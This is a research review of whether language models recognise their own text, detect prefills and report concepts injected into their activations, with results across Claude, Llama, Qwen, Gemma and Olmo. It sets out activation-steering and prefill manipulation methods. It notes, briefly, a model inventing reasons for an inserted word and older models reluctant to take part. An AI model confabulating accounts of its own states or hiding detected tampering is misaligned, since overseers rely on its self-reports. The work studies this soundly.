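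In *Know Thyself?*, Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) tested ten newer assistants, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, on 2,000 texts that the same ten models had written. The models averaged 82% accuracy on short texts and 72% on longer ones when asked whether a text was their own. Each model had written only a tenth of the texts, so it could have scored 90% by always answering no. When the models had to pick the author from a list of ten, they were right about 10 to 11% of the time, and 97.7% of their guesses for the longer texts named a GPT or Claude model.

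Naming the author is a poor test of whether a model recognises its own style, because the model must also know what it is called. In one case, GPT-5 reasoned that GPT-5 could not be the author because that model had not been released. In another, it leaned towards "no" because claiming authorship without certainty seemed unwise. This learned caution about making claims could hide an ability to recognise its own text.

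*Self-Generated Text Recognition* (St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues, 2026) attributes much of the disagreement to differences between the tests. The researchers tested as many as 21 assistants, varying the format and subject matter, and the models were generally more accurate when they compared two texts than when they judged one. Quality mattered in every format. The gap between two models' scores on Arena, a leaderboard based on people's votes, explained about a quarter to a third of the variation in a model's accuracy across opponents. In the two-text comparisons, judgements of authorship closely followed judgements of quality.

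Quality does not fully explain self-recognition, however. When St. Amand and colleagues estimated accuracy against an equally rated opponent, 21 of 23 model configurations picked their own text from a pair more often than chance. With single texts that appeared in the conversation as the assistant's own earlier replies, only 8 of 12 scored above chance, and all 12 were within five points of it. Assistants thus seem to recognise their own style to some extent, but the ability is fragile and easily confused with a preference for better text.

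A training experiment in the same study suggests that it is easy to change which style a model calls its own. St. Amand and colleagues finetuned three assistants on at most a few hundred examples, and the assistants generally became better at recognising their own text in formats and on subjects that the training had not covered. They could also train an assistant to claim another model's writing as its own, and this transferred in the same way. After OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B was trained to claim Qwen's writing, it ranked Qwen's answers higher when it acted as a judge. The models could evidently tell the styles apart well enough to learn to claim either one.

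### The Assistant as reference persona

Llama 3.1 70B is much better at recognising its own writing than the 8B model. In *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona*, Asvin G. (2026) showed the tuned 70B model one-sentence news summaries and famous passages such as the Declaration of Independence, and measured the probability that it named itself as the author. The probability was 0.85 to 0.88 for its own summaries and close to zero for human summaries and the famous passages. A model that has memorised the famous passages can predict them easily, so the tuned model was not simply naming itself as the author of any predictable text.

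It also identified its base model's summaries as its own about as often as it did the summaries it had written. The Assistant therefore does not seem to identify which version of the network produced a text. It may be judging whether it could have written the text, and it could have written a competent summary from its base model. The smaller chat model could tell its writing from its base model's, but Ackerman and Panickssery note that the base model's output was sometimes degenerate.

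G. then instructed the model to play 22 characters, among them a librarian, a pirate and a dragon. Each character wrote summaries, and the model judged in every role whether it had written them. It was most likely to identify a character's summaries as its own when playing that character, with an average probability of 0.78. As the Assistant, it identified the librarian's summaries as its own with a probability of 0.89, but the pirate's with only 0.05. The model's judgement of what it wrote therefore depends on the character it is playing.

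The judgements were not symmetrical. The pirate claimed the dragon's text with a probability of 0.97, while the dragon claimed the pirate's with a probability of only 0.30. G. looked for a rule that would predict such cases from entropy, which measures how uncertain the model is about the next token. For the most distinctive characters, the best predictor was:

uncertainty of the Assistant reading the text − uncertainty of the character reading the text

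A model playing a pirate tends to claim a text as its own when the text is much more predictable to the pirate than to the Assistant, and who actually wrote it matters less. When G. replaced the Assistant as the reference in this comparison with each of 22 alternatives, the Assistant remained among the three best references for seven of the eight most distinctive characters, and no alternative did as well. G. interprets the rule as an approximate likelihood-ratio test of whether a text is more likely to come from the model's current character or from the Assistant.

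The formula cannot explain the Assistant's own judgements, because the Assistant serves as the reference and the two terms are identical when it judges its own text. The Assistant apparently does not measure itself against the base model, since substituting the base model's uncertainty gave mediocre predictions for characters close to the Assistant. The evidence is correlational and comes from one network, so the likelihood-ratio interpretation remains a hypothesis.

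### Confidence on its own words

A model can respond to its own text without anyone asking about authorship. Asvin G. and Lindsey looked for such a response in the entropy of the model's next-token predictions:

H = −Σ p × log p

The sum runs over every possible next token, and with natural logarithms the unit is the nat. If four tokens are equally likely, the entropy is 1.39 nats. If one has a probability of 97% and the other three have 1% each, the entropy is 0.17 nats. Low entropy means the model assigns most of the probability to one or a few tokens.

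The tuned Llama 3.1 70B had a median entropy of 0.02 nats on its own chat replies and 1.74 nats on ordinary web text. Chat replies differ from web pages in many ways besides authorship, so Asvin G. and Lindsey ran a more controlled comparison. Llama and four other assistants, from the Qwen, Gemma, DeepSeek and Yi families, answered the same 20 questions, such as how vaccines work. Each model then read all five sets of answers and had its lowest entropy on its own. Unusually predictable prose from one model can't explain this result, because all five models would then have had their lowest entropy on that model's answers.

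The advantage remained when all five models played a pirate or a scientist. Within Llama, entropy was lowest when the default Assistant read its own text. The advantage was absent in models of about 2 billion parameters and reached 0.1 to 0.4 nats at about 70 billion. A reduction of that size is equivalent to choosing among roughly 10 to 33% fewer options at each step, and is modest compared with the gap between chat and web text.

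The base version of Llama 3.1 70B had almost the same entropy when reading the same answers, regardless of their source. But the answers labelled as its own came from the tuned version, so this tested whether the base model recognised text from a closely related model. The 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 provides a better comparison because each checkpoint read text it had generated. Asvin G. and Lindsey placed the text in the assistant's turn, in the user's turn, or outside any chat format.

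| Olmo 3 32B: entropy on own text compared with other models' text (Asvin G. and Lindsey) | Assistant's turn | User's turn | No chat format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | No clear difference | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| After SFT | Lower | Higher | Higher |
| After DPO | Lower | Lower | Lower |
| After RL | Lower, by more | Lower, by more | Lower, by more |

SFT produced the effect only when the model was in its trained role. DPO extended the effect to text outside that role, and RL widened the gap, most strongly outside the assistant's turn. The base model was as large as the tuned models that showed the effect, so size does not explain why the base model didn't show it.

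Low entropy is weaker evidence of recognition than a correct answer about authorship. Post-training may lead a model to write familiar kinds of text, which it would predict confidently whoever wrote them. Asvin G. and Lindsey report a further sign that the model treats its own replies differently. When it reads them, its activations track entropy and surprise along one set of directions. When it reads another model's replies in the same chat format, the directions are almost at right angles to the first set. On web text, the tuned model mostly keeps the base model's directions. However, the other model's replies came from a Qwen model with only 3 billion parameters, so the change could partly reflect their style or quality.

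### What the base model already has

The base model has a more general mechanism that could contribute to the effect, since unsurprising text makes it more confident about what comes next. Asvin G. and Lindsey measured this by adding one token to a fixed context and observing how the entropy of the following prediction changed. They chose tokens ranging from the model's favourite to quite unlikely ones. If H is the entropy before the token, H′ the entropy after it, and S the token's surprise (−log of its probability), the results roughly fit a straight line:

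(H′ − H) ÷ H ≈ a × (S − H) ÷ H + β

The slope a measures how strongly the model reacts when a token is more or less surprising than expected. It was similar for the base model on web text, the tuned model on web text and the tuned model in a chat. The constant β is the change after a token that is exactly as surprising as expected. It was near zero for both models on web text but strongly negative in the chat. Post-training therefore left the reaction to surprise largely unchanged but added a steady drift towards confidence in conversations.

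This formula may explain why a base model would show no advantage on its own text even if it tracked surprise well. Tokens that a model draws from its own probabilities are, on average, exactly as surprising as it expects. If β is near zero, the model's entropy should then stay level, as the base Llama's did when it generated text at a temperature of 1. An assistant's conventional prose may surprise a base model less than expected, and so make it more confident than its own varied writing does. Comparing the model's own text with others' would then miss the base model's sensitivity to surprise.

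Asvin G. and Lindsey suggest that this sensitivity could produce the tuned model's advantage through a feedback loop. In this loop, training on consistent assistant replies makes the model more confident in that role, so its replies contain fewer surprises, and the mechanism that existed before this training responds to the lack of surprise by making the model more confident still. They have not shown that the loop accounts for the whole effect, or how the activations that track surprise change the entropy.

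### Noticing a prefill

A tuned model also forms firmer plans for its reply, which it can compare with a prefill. Asvin G. and Lindsey asked the base and tuned versions of Llama 3.1 70B to think of an example of something, such as a food or a sport, and explain why it was interesting. Over 50 attempts at each of eight such prompts, the tuned model kept choosing the same few topics, while the base model's choices varied more.

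They then took an opening such as "Haggis is", which the tuned model had written when asked to describe haggis, and inserted it after the open request to think of a food. The model's entropy over the rest of the reply was higher than when the same opening followed the request to describe haggis. The words were the model's own in both cases, so the difference depended on whether they suited the context. The base model showed the reverse pattern, perhaps because the opening narrowed down a choice that the open request had left to the model.

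The tuned model could also report prefills when a system prompt warned that its answer might begin with one. With short prefills on five topics, it gave the verdict "prefilled" a probability of 0.56 to 0.99. To see what this verdict depended on, the researchers changed the information that the model stores about each word of the user's request and draws on at later positions. For example, replacing the stored request for any food with a request for haggis made the model accept the haggis prefill. The probability of a "prefilled" verdict fell below 0.01 for four topics and to 0.16 for the fifth. When the model had answered the open request freely, the same replacement meant that its answer no longer matched the stored request, and it wrongly reported a prefill. This happened for all eight topics, at least when the researchers made the replacement at the right point in the reply.

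The swap worked even after the answer was complete, as long as it came before the model began to assess it. So the model seems to make the comparison when it has to give a verdict, while the entropy effect operates throughout the reply. To test whether the comparison and the entropy effect use the same information, Asvin G. and Lindsey split the effect of the swap in two. The part along the directions for entropy and surprise left the verdict unchanged, and the remainder reproduced the whole effect. The model's explicit report of a prefill is therefore not simply a measure of its surprise.

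The experiment shows less clearly what the model compares. Asvin G. and Lindsey describe the stored information as the model's intention, but it also includes the request. After the swap, the model may be checking whether an answer about haggis fits a request about haggis, which requires no memory of a plan. The model's explanations do not settle this. In one example, it justified a correct verdict by saying the opening was more poetic than its usual tone.

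Lindsey came closer to isolating an intention in experiments on Claude models. He gave the model a sentence, asked for the first word that came to mind, and prefilled its reply with an unrelated word, such as "bread". When he asked whether it had meant to say that, the model usually apologised and called it an accident. He then repeated the test, but added the activation pattern for "bread" while the model read the original sentence, before the prefilled word. This time the model often accepted the word as intentional and invented a reason for it.

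Planting an unrelated concept did not have this effect, and neither did planting the matching concept after the prefill. The conversation text was the same each time, so the model's judgement must have depended partly on its earlier activations. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 showed the effect most strongly. In Opus 4.1 it peaked slightly past the middle of the network, at an earlier layer than the layer that worked best for reporting planted concepts. These experiments compared assistants, so they do not show whether a base model could make the same check.

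In ordinary use, detection also relies on cruder clues, such as style and stray formatting. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) inserted text into models' replies that contradicted their consistent preferences, for example by favouring blockbuster games over indie ones. When asked, Claude Opus 4.5 detected 9 to 35% of these prefills, depending on where they appeared, and never flagged its own text as inserted. It rarely mentioned a prefill without being asked. Style and formatting strongly affected which prefills it detected. It often returned to its usual preference without identifying the prefill, so a model that does this has not necessarily recognised that the text wasn't its own.

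A model may rely more on entropy when judging whether it wrote a finished text than when detecting a prefill. When G. steered the tuned Llama 3.1 70B along an entropy direction in its early layers, the model's probability of identifying a summary as its own ranged from about 0.99 to 0.05, regardless of who had written it. The effect came mainly from steering on the words before the summary. Steering on the summary alone, in either direction, made the model classify its own text as someone else's. Entropy-related activations can therefore control the model's answer, but the model does not seem to reach that answer by measuring how predictable each word of the summary is.

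### A missing ability or a missing self

A base model has no usual voice, and text it writes in any voice is equally its own, so it may have no single author to recognise. The question "Did you write this?" is then ill-defined. A wrong answer may show that the model lacks a self to compare the text with, rather than the ability to compare.

Several of the results fit this objection. The tuned Llama claims a pirate's text as its own when it plays the pirate, and its base model's text when it plays the Assistant, so it recognises something closer to a character than to a particular network. The GPT-OSS experiment shows that a small amount of training can make a model claim another author's style as its own. The base model already reacts to surprise, and its activations distinguish assistant-like prose from human prose. Post-training could add a consistent author and a habit of answering questions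 about that author, while leaving most of the text analysis unchanged.

The entropy tests are harder to explain in this way because they did not ask the base model anything, so it did not need to understand "you" or know its name. It still showed no advantage on its own text. Asvin G. and Lindsey found a much weaker effect in the base Llama than in the tuned version when the models read texts from eight personas under matching and mismatched persona prompts. But a base model may not treat an instruction to be a pirate as a description of itself, and the comparison may also have missed the base model's sensitivity to surprise for the reason given above.

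For explicit judgements, the strict version of the elicitation hypothesis has little support, since no one has yet got a base model to say reliably whether it wrote a text. Adding worked examples to the prompt would not settle the question because, as St. Amand and colleagues point out, a model could solve such a test partly by continuing the pattern in the examples.

A more informative experiment would finetune a base model on the work of one consistent author, such as a diarist, without any conversations or questions about authorship. If the model became more confident on diary entries it had generated than on equally predictable entries from other models trained on the same diary, training on a consistent author would be enough to produce the implicit effect. If the effect appeared only after training in the assistant's role, post-training would have to contribute something beyond a consistent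 author.

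## Reporting a concept planted in its activations

A base model that fails to recognise its own text may have no consistent self to recognise. Concept injection avoids this problem because researchers create the state that the model has to report. They add the activation pattern of a concept, such as bread, to the model's activations as it runs, then ask whether it notices anything. They can do this with both base models and assistants, and nothing in the text of the conversation reveals the injection. Ordinary training includes no such injections, so a model that detects one must be using something it learned for another purpose.

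### Lindsey's protocol

Lindsey developed the standard version of the test on Anthropic's Claude models. It has five steps:

1. The model reads "Tell me about bread", and the researcher records its activations just before the reply. Subtracting the average activations for other words leaves a vector for bread. Lindsey's main test used 50 randomly chosen words.
2. A prompt tells the model that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into its mind and will do so on half of the trials. A prefilled "Ok" acknowledges this.
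3. The researcher asks whether the model detects an injected thought and, if so, what it is about.
4. On injection trials, the researcher adds the vector at one layer, from just before the question to the end of the reply. On control trials, the activations stay as they are.
5. A second model grades the reply. To succeed, the reply must be coherent, report an injected thought, name the right concept, and report the thought before mentioning the concept.

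The order matters because a strong bread vector makes the model likely to write "bread", and the model could then infer from its own output that something was wrong. One reply counts as a failure because Claude Opus 4.1 denied detecting anything, wrote "amphitheaters" in the middle of a sentence, and only then changed its answer.

A bread vector can put the word "bread" into a reply directly, but it has no obvious connection to the word "yes". Lindsey argues that a model needs some internal record that its state is unusual to answer the yes-or-no question correctly.

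### Results for Claude

Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 did best, succeeding on about 20% of trials at the best injection strength and the best layer, which was roughly two-thirds of the way through the network. None of the production models raised a false alarm in 100 control trials. The models usually missed weak injections, and strong ones overwhelmed them. Given a strong vector for dust, one model described a faint speck of dust as if it could see it. Sometimes the concept showed up in a denial, as when a model said that it detected nothing and that the ocean remained calm.

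Lindsey checked whether the model was claiming detections only so that it could talk about the concept. He changed the prompt so that the model could discuss a concept of its choice if it detected nothing, and it still reported injections in 18% of 50 trials. Random vectors worked much less well than concept vectors, with only 9 successes in 100 trials even at a size equivalent to four times the usual strength. Explaining the experiment in the prompt also improved detection. When Lindsey instead asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, injection raised the share of "yes" answers from 20% to 42%, but only 2 of 50 replies seemed to reflect the injected concept.

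Anthropic also has "helpful-only" variants of these models, which it trained to avoid refusals. Each variant shares a base model with a production model, so any difference between the two comes from post-training. Some older production models were reluctant to take part, and their helpful-only variants did better. Other helpful-only variants raised many false alarms. The variants of Sonnet 3.5, Haiku 3.5 and Opus 3 reported an injection significantly more often when there was one.

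The base models had fairly high false alarm rates, and none had a net score above zero. Lindsey's net score is the rate of correctly named concepts minus the rate of false alarms, so a model gets no credit for detecting a concept it cannot name. Suppose a model says "yes" on 60% of injection trials and 40% of control trials, but names the right concept on only 10% of injection trials. Its answers depend on whether a concept was injected, yet its net score is −30 points. Lindsey's result therefore shows that base models fail the full task, but not whether they can detect an injection.

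### Replications and a failure on Llama 3.1 405B

One attempt to repeat the experiment on Llama 3.1 405B, the largest model Meta has released openly, failed in all 400 injection trials. This raised the possibility that the ability depends on Anthropic's post-training. But the attempt tested only two concepts, used a compressed copy of the model, and injected the concepts only at layer 70 or later out of 126.

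In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) tested the same model with 821 concepts and a wider range of layers. Llama reported 31.7% of injections at layer 30 but only 4.3% at layer 70. It named the right concept in 12.9% of trials at layer 30 and 0.7% at layer 80. The failed replication had thus tested layers where the effect is weakest. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B detected 53.9% of injections at its best layer.

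These rates cover only coherent replies, and Lederman and Mahowald kept settings in which as few as 5% of replies were coherent. Correct detections therefore make up a smaller share of all trials. Neither model raised a false alarm, but there were only 50 control trials for Llama and 30 for Qwen. Zero false alarms in 30 trials is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of nearly 10%.

### A general push towards "yes"

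Injection disturbs much of the network's computation, so it could make the model less sure of any answer. A model that normally denies having injected thoughts would then say "yes" more often without monitoring anything. Lindsey tested this by injecting the same vectors while asking Opus 4.1 unrelated questions whose answer is "no". Injection did not make the model say "yes" to these questions more often.

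The forum post *Introspection or entropy?* objects that counting answers can miss such a push. A model gives "yes" and "no" each a score, and their probabilities depend on the gap between the scores. If "yes" is 10 points behind, a push of 4 points raises its probability from 0.005% to 0.25%, which would hardly ever change the answer. If "yes" is only 4 points behind, the same push raises its probability from 1.8% to 50%. The post therefore compares the change in the gap on the detection question with the change on factual questions, such as whether the Earth is flat.

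Across 14 open models, the average difference between the two changes was 0.013 points, with a confidence interval from −0.14 to 0.16. For individual models, the difference ranged from +4.14 for a small Qwen model to −2.83 for a larger one. Injection also moved confident "yes" answers towards "no", such as the answer to whether the Earth is round. This suggests that injection pushes answers towards uncertainty more than towards "yes".

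The average is weak evidence against detection because the test covered seven depths and five strengths, while successful reports tend to cluster in a narrow range. A *Latent Introspection* researcher also pointed out in a comment on the post that the vector was still active while the model answered, so it could affect the answer directly. In *Latent Introspection*, the injection stops before the model is asked about it, and the model can still identify the concept, which a general push on its answers would not explain.

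While injecting concepts into Qwen, Lederman and Mahowald asked it control questions about whether another model had received an injection, whether Qwen felt as though it had hands, and whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. At many layers, Qwen said "yes" about the other model as often as about itself. At layer 30, with the strongest injection, it said "yes" to the hands question in 29% of coherent replies and to the cow question in 16.3%. Both rates were below its detection rate at the same layer. Part of the detection rate in open models therefore probably comes from injection biasing them toward "yes" on questions of this kind, but this bias does not account for all of it.

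In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) ask the model where a concept was injected, if anywhere, instead of asking a yes-or-no question. Their prompt contains ten labelled words, and they inject a concept at one of them or at none. The model must give the label of the affected word or answer "none". They score only the first token of the answer, so the model cannot use its own reply as a clue and no second model has to grade the answer.

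| Average over six ways of labelling the words | Right position named, after an injection | "None" answered, with no injection |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 54.5% | 89.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44.3% | 62.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 66.0% | 87.8% |

Guessing among the ten positions would be right 10% of the time. A general push towards "yes" would not help a model choose the right position, and accuracy was below chance with random vectors of the same size. Zou and colleagues used the concepts, layer and strength that had worked best in a preliminary round, so these rates do not describe a typical injection. The results also depended on the labels. With shuffled digits, Llama correctly answered "none" on only 13% of trials without an injection. The experiment strengthens the case that assistants can detect injections, but it does not show when they learned to, because all three models were instruction-tuned.

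### Detecting a disturbance without knowing its content

A model may detect that something is wrong without identifying what. When Qwen reported an injection but named the wrong concept, its answer was "apple" 74.8% of the time. "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong answer. The other wrong answers tended to be common, concrete and pleasant words, whatever concept Lederman and Mahowald had injected.

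Lederman and Mahowald could also change how often the models named the concept without changing detection as much. Replacing the prefilled "Ok" with the concept's name raised Qwen's rate of correct naming by up to 17.7 points and its detection rate by up to 11.4. Stopping the injection at the end of the prompt barely changed detection, but it made Qwen mention the concept much less often when the injection was at later layers. In one set of trials with injection at earlier layers, wrong guesses appeared about 12 words into the reply, while correct ones took between 15 and 43 words on average. They conclude that the model first detects a disturbance and then guesses its content, and that the continuing injection gradually pulls the guess towards the right word.

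*Introspection or entropy?* reports a similar result from a test that asks models about a specific concept. Injecting a very different concept moved their answers towards "yes" about as much as injecting the one they were asked about. *Latent Introspection* is evidence that information about the concept persists after the injection stops. Lederman and Mahowald accept this but doubt that the model's detection mechanism uses that information.

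The disturbance may also come from the prompt. *Can LLMs Introspect?* adds a third condition in which the researchers leave the activations unchanged and use the prompt to tell the model that it is obsessed with a concept and that everything it wants to say relates to it. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B passed the ordinary test with few false alarms, and Llama's detection rate was well above Claude's. But both models also often reported an injected thought in the new condition. When the researchers offered "the prompt was manipulated" as a separate answer, Llama performed near chance and mostly chose "injection", while Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened.

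The researchers conclude that success on the ordinary test could reflect a general sensitivity to anything irregular. Zou and colleagues reply that noticing an internal change still counts as introspection if the report depends on that change and is not a direct translation of it into words. If the ability is only a general sensitivity, it is more plausible that post-training unlocked it, because a base model benefits from noticing when text takes an unexpected turn but has no obvious use for detecting tampering.

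### Gemma 3 before and after post-training

Macar and colleagues compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 3 27B. They measured detection separately from naming, which avoids the problem with Lindsey's net score. The tuned model's figures at strength 4 come from 500 concepts with 100 trials each.

| Gemma 3 27B | Reports an injection when there is one | Reports an injection when there is none |
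|---|---|---|
| Base, strengths up to 4 | 39.5–41.7% | 42.3% |
| Tuned, strength 2 | 10.8% | 0% |
| Tuned, strength 4 | 38.2% | 0% |

The useful measure is how much more often a model says "yes" with an injection than without one. At strength 4, the difference is 38.2 points for the tuned model and −2.7 for the base model. The tuned model misses most injections, but in these trials it was right every time it reported one. The base model says "yes" about as often without an injection as with one. If half of the trials contain an injection, a "yes" from the base model leaves the probability of one at 48 to 50%, so its answer is uninformative. The detection rate alone is therefore misleading, since it is nearly four times as high for the base model as for the tuned model at strength 2, and slightly higher at strength 4.

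The tuned model's detection rate also varied widely between concepts. It detected 55 of the 500 concepts at least 90% of the time and never detected 63. It detected garlic in every trial and silk in none. The absence of false alarms also depends on how the trials were numbered. Macar and colleagues used the numbers 1 to 10, but noticed that some other numbers produced false reports. "Trial 30" reliably made the model claim to detect apples.

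The push towards uncertainty could explain the difference between the two versions without self-monitoring. The base model's answers are already close to an even split, so making it less certain would barely change them. The tuned model almost always says "no", so the same push would produce some "yes" answers, and only on injection trials. Post-training would then only have needed to teach the model to deny injections firmly. Lindsey's control questions are evidence against this being the full explanation, because the tuned Claude also answers those with a firm "no" and injection did not change its answers. Macar and colleagues also found an internal mechanism in the tuned Gemma that is much weaker in the base model.

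### Preference training and the Olmo checkpoints

Macar and colleagues tested the public checkpoints of Olmo 3.1 32B to find the training stage at which detection appears. The base model and the SFT checkpoint often reported an injection when there was none, and did so no more often when there was one. After DPO, false alarms fell to around zero but the model still reported some real injections, so its reporting rate was 9.8 points higher with an injection than without.

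The researchers then trained the SFT checkpoint themselves with one pass through 5,000 preference pairs from Olmo's own data. By changing one part of the training at a time, they could see which part mattered.

| Training of Olmo 3.1 32B | Detection rate minus false alarm rate, in points | Injections detected and correctly named |
|---|---|---|
| Standard DPO | +14.4 | 7.0% |
| DPO without the frozen reference copy | +12.8 | 5.8% |
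| DPO on the base model, skipping SFT | +8.4 | 2.4% |
| DPO with randomly shuffled preferences | +0.6 | 3.6% |
| DPO with reversed preferences | −21.8 | 1.0% |
| Official SFT checkpoint, no further training | −11.5 | 1.7% |
| Further SFT on the preferred replies | −13.5 | 4.6% |
| Further SFT on the rejected replies | −16.2 | 4.6% |

The training must contrast a preferred reply with a worse one. Training on the preferred replies alone does not help, and neither does contrast without a consistent preference. A different loss function that also contrasts the two replies worked as well as DPO, reaching a difference of 14.3 points. The success rate in the last column is again misleading. After further SFT on the preferred replies, the model correctly named more injected concepts than the official DPO checkpoint (4.6% against 3.5%), even though it claimed detections more often when there was nothing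 to detect.

The subject of the pairs mattered little. Macar and colleagues divided the data into eight domains, including maths, code and safety, and the difference stayed between 8.3 and 14.2 points whichever one they removed. Training on a single domain gave differences ranging from 3.8 points for safety to 14.9 for multilingual data, with 8.3 for code. The safety result is barely distinguishable from zero, but the others are clearly positive.

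Supporters of the elicitation hypothesis can point out that these pairs do not teach the task and 5,000 of them are probably too few to build a detector from scratch. DPO's success on the base model also shows that the detector does not come from SFT.

The result is also consistent with the acquisition hypothesis. The researchers trained additional weights throughout the network, which leaves much more room for new computation than a single added vector does. The same method also had little effect on the Gemma base model, where DPO produced a difference of at most 4.6 points, compared with 38.2 for Google's tuned model. The setting that worked best for Olmo gave −4.9. Macar and colleagues suggest that Google's post-training includes further stages or data that they could not reproduce. If a little training were enough to unlock an ability the base model already had, DPO should have recovered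 more of it.

The most natural reading is that Olmo's base model already has a usable sensitivity to disturbances in its activations, and that preference training either connects this sensitivity to the model's answer or makes its default answer stable enough for a disturbance to have a visible effect. It is unknown why the contrast in preference training would do this, and Macar and colleagues did not identify how post-training produces the change.

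Whether SFT fails also depends on what the examples contain. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) describes supervised training on the injection task itself, and Macar and colleagues cite a study by Rivera and Africa in which finetuning on the task raised detection to as much as 95.5% on new concepts. SFT can teach the task when the examples demonstrate it, but ordinary assistant replies apparently lack the right training signal.

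### Scores below chance

A model that could not detect injections should score about zero. The SFT checkpoint scored −11.5, which means that injection made it less likely to report an injection. At least three explanations are possible.

The model may have the signal but map it to the opposite answer. DPO would then only have to reverse an existing connection, which would strongly support elicitation. The Apertus base model did something similar with negated statements, answering worse than chance although its activations separated true from false perfectly.

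A less interesting possibility is that injection garbles some replies, since the grading model was instructed to count incoherent replies as "no". Suppose the SFT checkpoint would say "yes" on half of all trials with or without injection, but injection makes a quarter of its replies incoherent. Its measured detection rate would fall to 37.5%, and the difference would be −12.5 points, close to the actual result, even if the checkpoint couldn't detect injection at all.

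The third explanation is the push towards uncertainty, which would reduce the SFT checkpoint's "yes" answers if the checkpoint leans towards "yes" by default.

The other training runs do not settle the question. Reversed preferences gave the lowest score, which is expected if DPO controls the direction in which the model interprets a signal. But they also train the model to write worse replies, which may break down more easily under injection. Shuffled preferences raised the score from −11.5 to about zero, although they taught no consistent preference. A model that gives the same answer on every trial also scores zero, so almost half of the 26-point improvement under standard DPO could come from removing whatever caused the negative score.

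Scoring the first token, as Zou and colleagues do, would remove most of the effect of incoherent replies. If the negative score remained, researchers could inject the same concepts while asking unrelated questions to which the SFT checkpoint usually says "yes". If the injections made the model more uncertain, it would say "yes" to these questions less often too, whereas a reversed detection signal would affect only its answers to the question about injections.

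### Whether the base models had a fair test

A poor prompt can hide a model's ability. In *Latent Introspection*, adding accurate information to the prompt about how introspection might work in language models raised a Qwen model's sensitivity to injections from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points. A base model that fails with one standard prompt might also do better with another.

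The chat format is an obstacle to testing base models. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) reports that the base version of Qwen3 1.7B produced gibberish from chat-formatted prompts, and recommends giving base models worked examples in a matching format instead. Macar and colleagues avoided the problem by writing the conversation as plain text with "User" and "Assistant" labels. The tuned Gemma still detected injections in this format, less often than in its normal chat format but without false alarms. Plain text therefore does not prevent detection in a model already trained to be the Assistant.

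However, the tuned model began to make false claims when the prompt described a conversation between two people, Alice and Bob, or asked for a scene in which an AI reports its internal state. If the base model was also writing a scene, it would be fairer to compare it with the tuned model writing fiction than with the tuned model speaking as itself.

Researchers could make the task clearer to a base model by showing it several earlier trials in one prompt, injecting a concept during some of them, and labeling each trial correctly. Only the model's own activations would distinguish the trials, so it would have to use them to continue the pattern. If it succeeded on new concepts, the base model would already have a signal that a few examples could connect to an answer. If it failed at several injection layers and strengths, while the tuned model succeeded with the same prompt, the case that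 post-training creates the ability would be much stronger.

### More recent models

Most of this evidence comes from models released in 2024 and 2025, including the three that Zou and colleagues tested in September 2026. Lindsey found the highest success rates in the newest and most capable models he tested, although capability did not predict success well among the others. Current assistants may therefore detect injections at higher rates than those reported here.

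Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026) identifies the part of a model's activations that represents words the model is ready to say, with much of the work on Claude Sonnet 4.5. It finds that this part takes on the Assistant's point of view after post-training. Reactions such as empathy or concern about safety appear in it while the model is still reading the user's message, and the word "BUT" appears when a prefill makes the model act against its preferences. The paper does not measure how often the base model detects injected concepts, but its comparison of models before and after post-training suggests that post-training changes which internal states are available for the model to report, as well as its willingness to report them.

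## Detection signals that the model carries but does not report

The tuned Gemma 3 27B fails to report most injected concepts, but its internal activations may still carry a detection signal that doesn't reach the answer. If so, a small intervention could make the model report many more of them. Researchers have found good evidence of such hidden signals in tuned models but have studied base models much less, so it is harder to say how much of the detection mechanism comes from pretraining.

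### Evidence carriers and gates

In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar and colleagues traced how an injection at layer 37 of Gemma's 62 layers changes the model's answer from "no" to "yes". Each layer has attention heads and a feed-forward part, which processes each position separately. The researchers replaced the output of one part at a time with its average from runs without an injection. Replacing attention outputs had little effect, but replacing the feed-forward output of layer 45 cut detection from 39.0% to 24.2%. That output was also the only one that clearly raised detection when copied from a run with an injection into a run without one.

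To see what the feed-forward parts compute, the researchers used transcoders, which are networks that learn to reproduce a feed-forward part's output as a sum of features, much as sparse autoencoders do for activations. They selected the 200 features that push the answer most strongly towards "No" and called them gates. In ordinary text, many gates respond just before a "no", as in "I can't say no". The top gate is most active when nothing is injected, and its activity falls as the injection gets stronger, whether the researchers add or subtract the concept's vector.

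Macar and colleagues call the features that suppress the gates evidence carriers. There are hundreds of thousands of them, mostly in the layers just after the injection, and each becomes steadily more active as the injection gets stronger. Some respond to particular subjects. For example, a geology feature becomes active when the injected concept is granite. Others respond to exclamations and informal phrases, and become active for many concepts.

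An injection thus activates the carriers, which suppress the gates and weaken the default "No". This circuit resembles one in Claude 3.5 Haiku that declines questions by default until a familiar name switches it off. Macar and colleagues tested the first circuit by resetting features to their values from runs without an injection, and by copying feature values from injected runs into clean ones.

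| Gemma 3 27B, tuned (Macar and colleagues) | Detection before | Detection after |
|---|---|---|
| Injection present, gates reset | 39.5% | 10.1% |
| No injection, gate values copied in | 0% | up to 25.1% |
| Injection present, 441,000 carriers reset | 38.6% | 13.8% |
| No injection, carrier values copied in | 0% | about 10.5% |

Resetting at most 200 gates removed about three-quarters of detection, while no small set of carriers had much effect. Copying in the gate values produced only part of the normal detection rate, so the gates are not the whole mechanism. The 200 features that most strongly promote "Yes" had no measurable effect. An injection therefore seems to produce a "yes" mainly by weakening the model's tendency to answer "no".

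The circuit also helps explain the missed injections. Gemma never reports an injection of "monuments", yet resetting the carriers during that injection made the top gate much more active. The carriers had been suppressing the gate, but not enough to change the answer.

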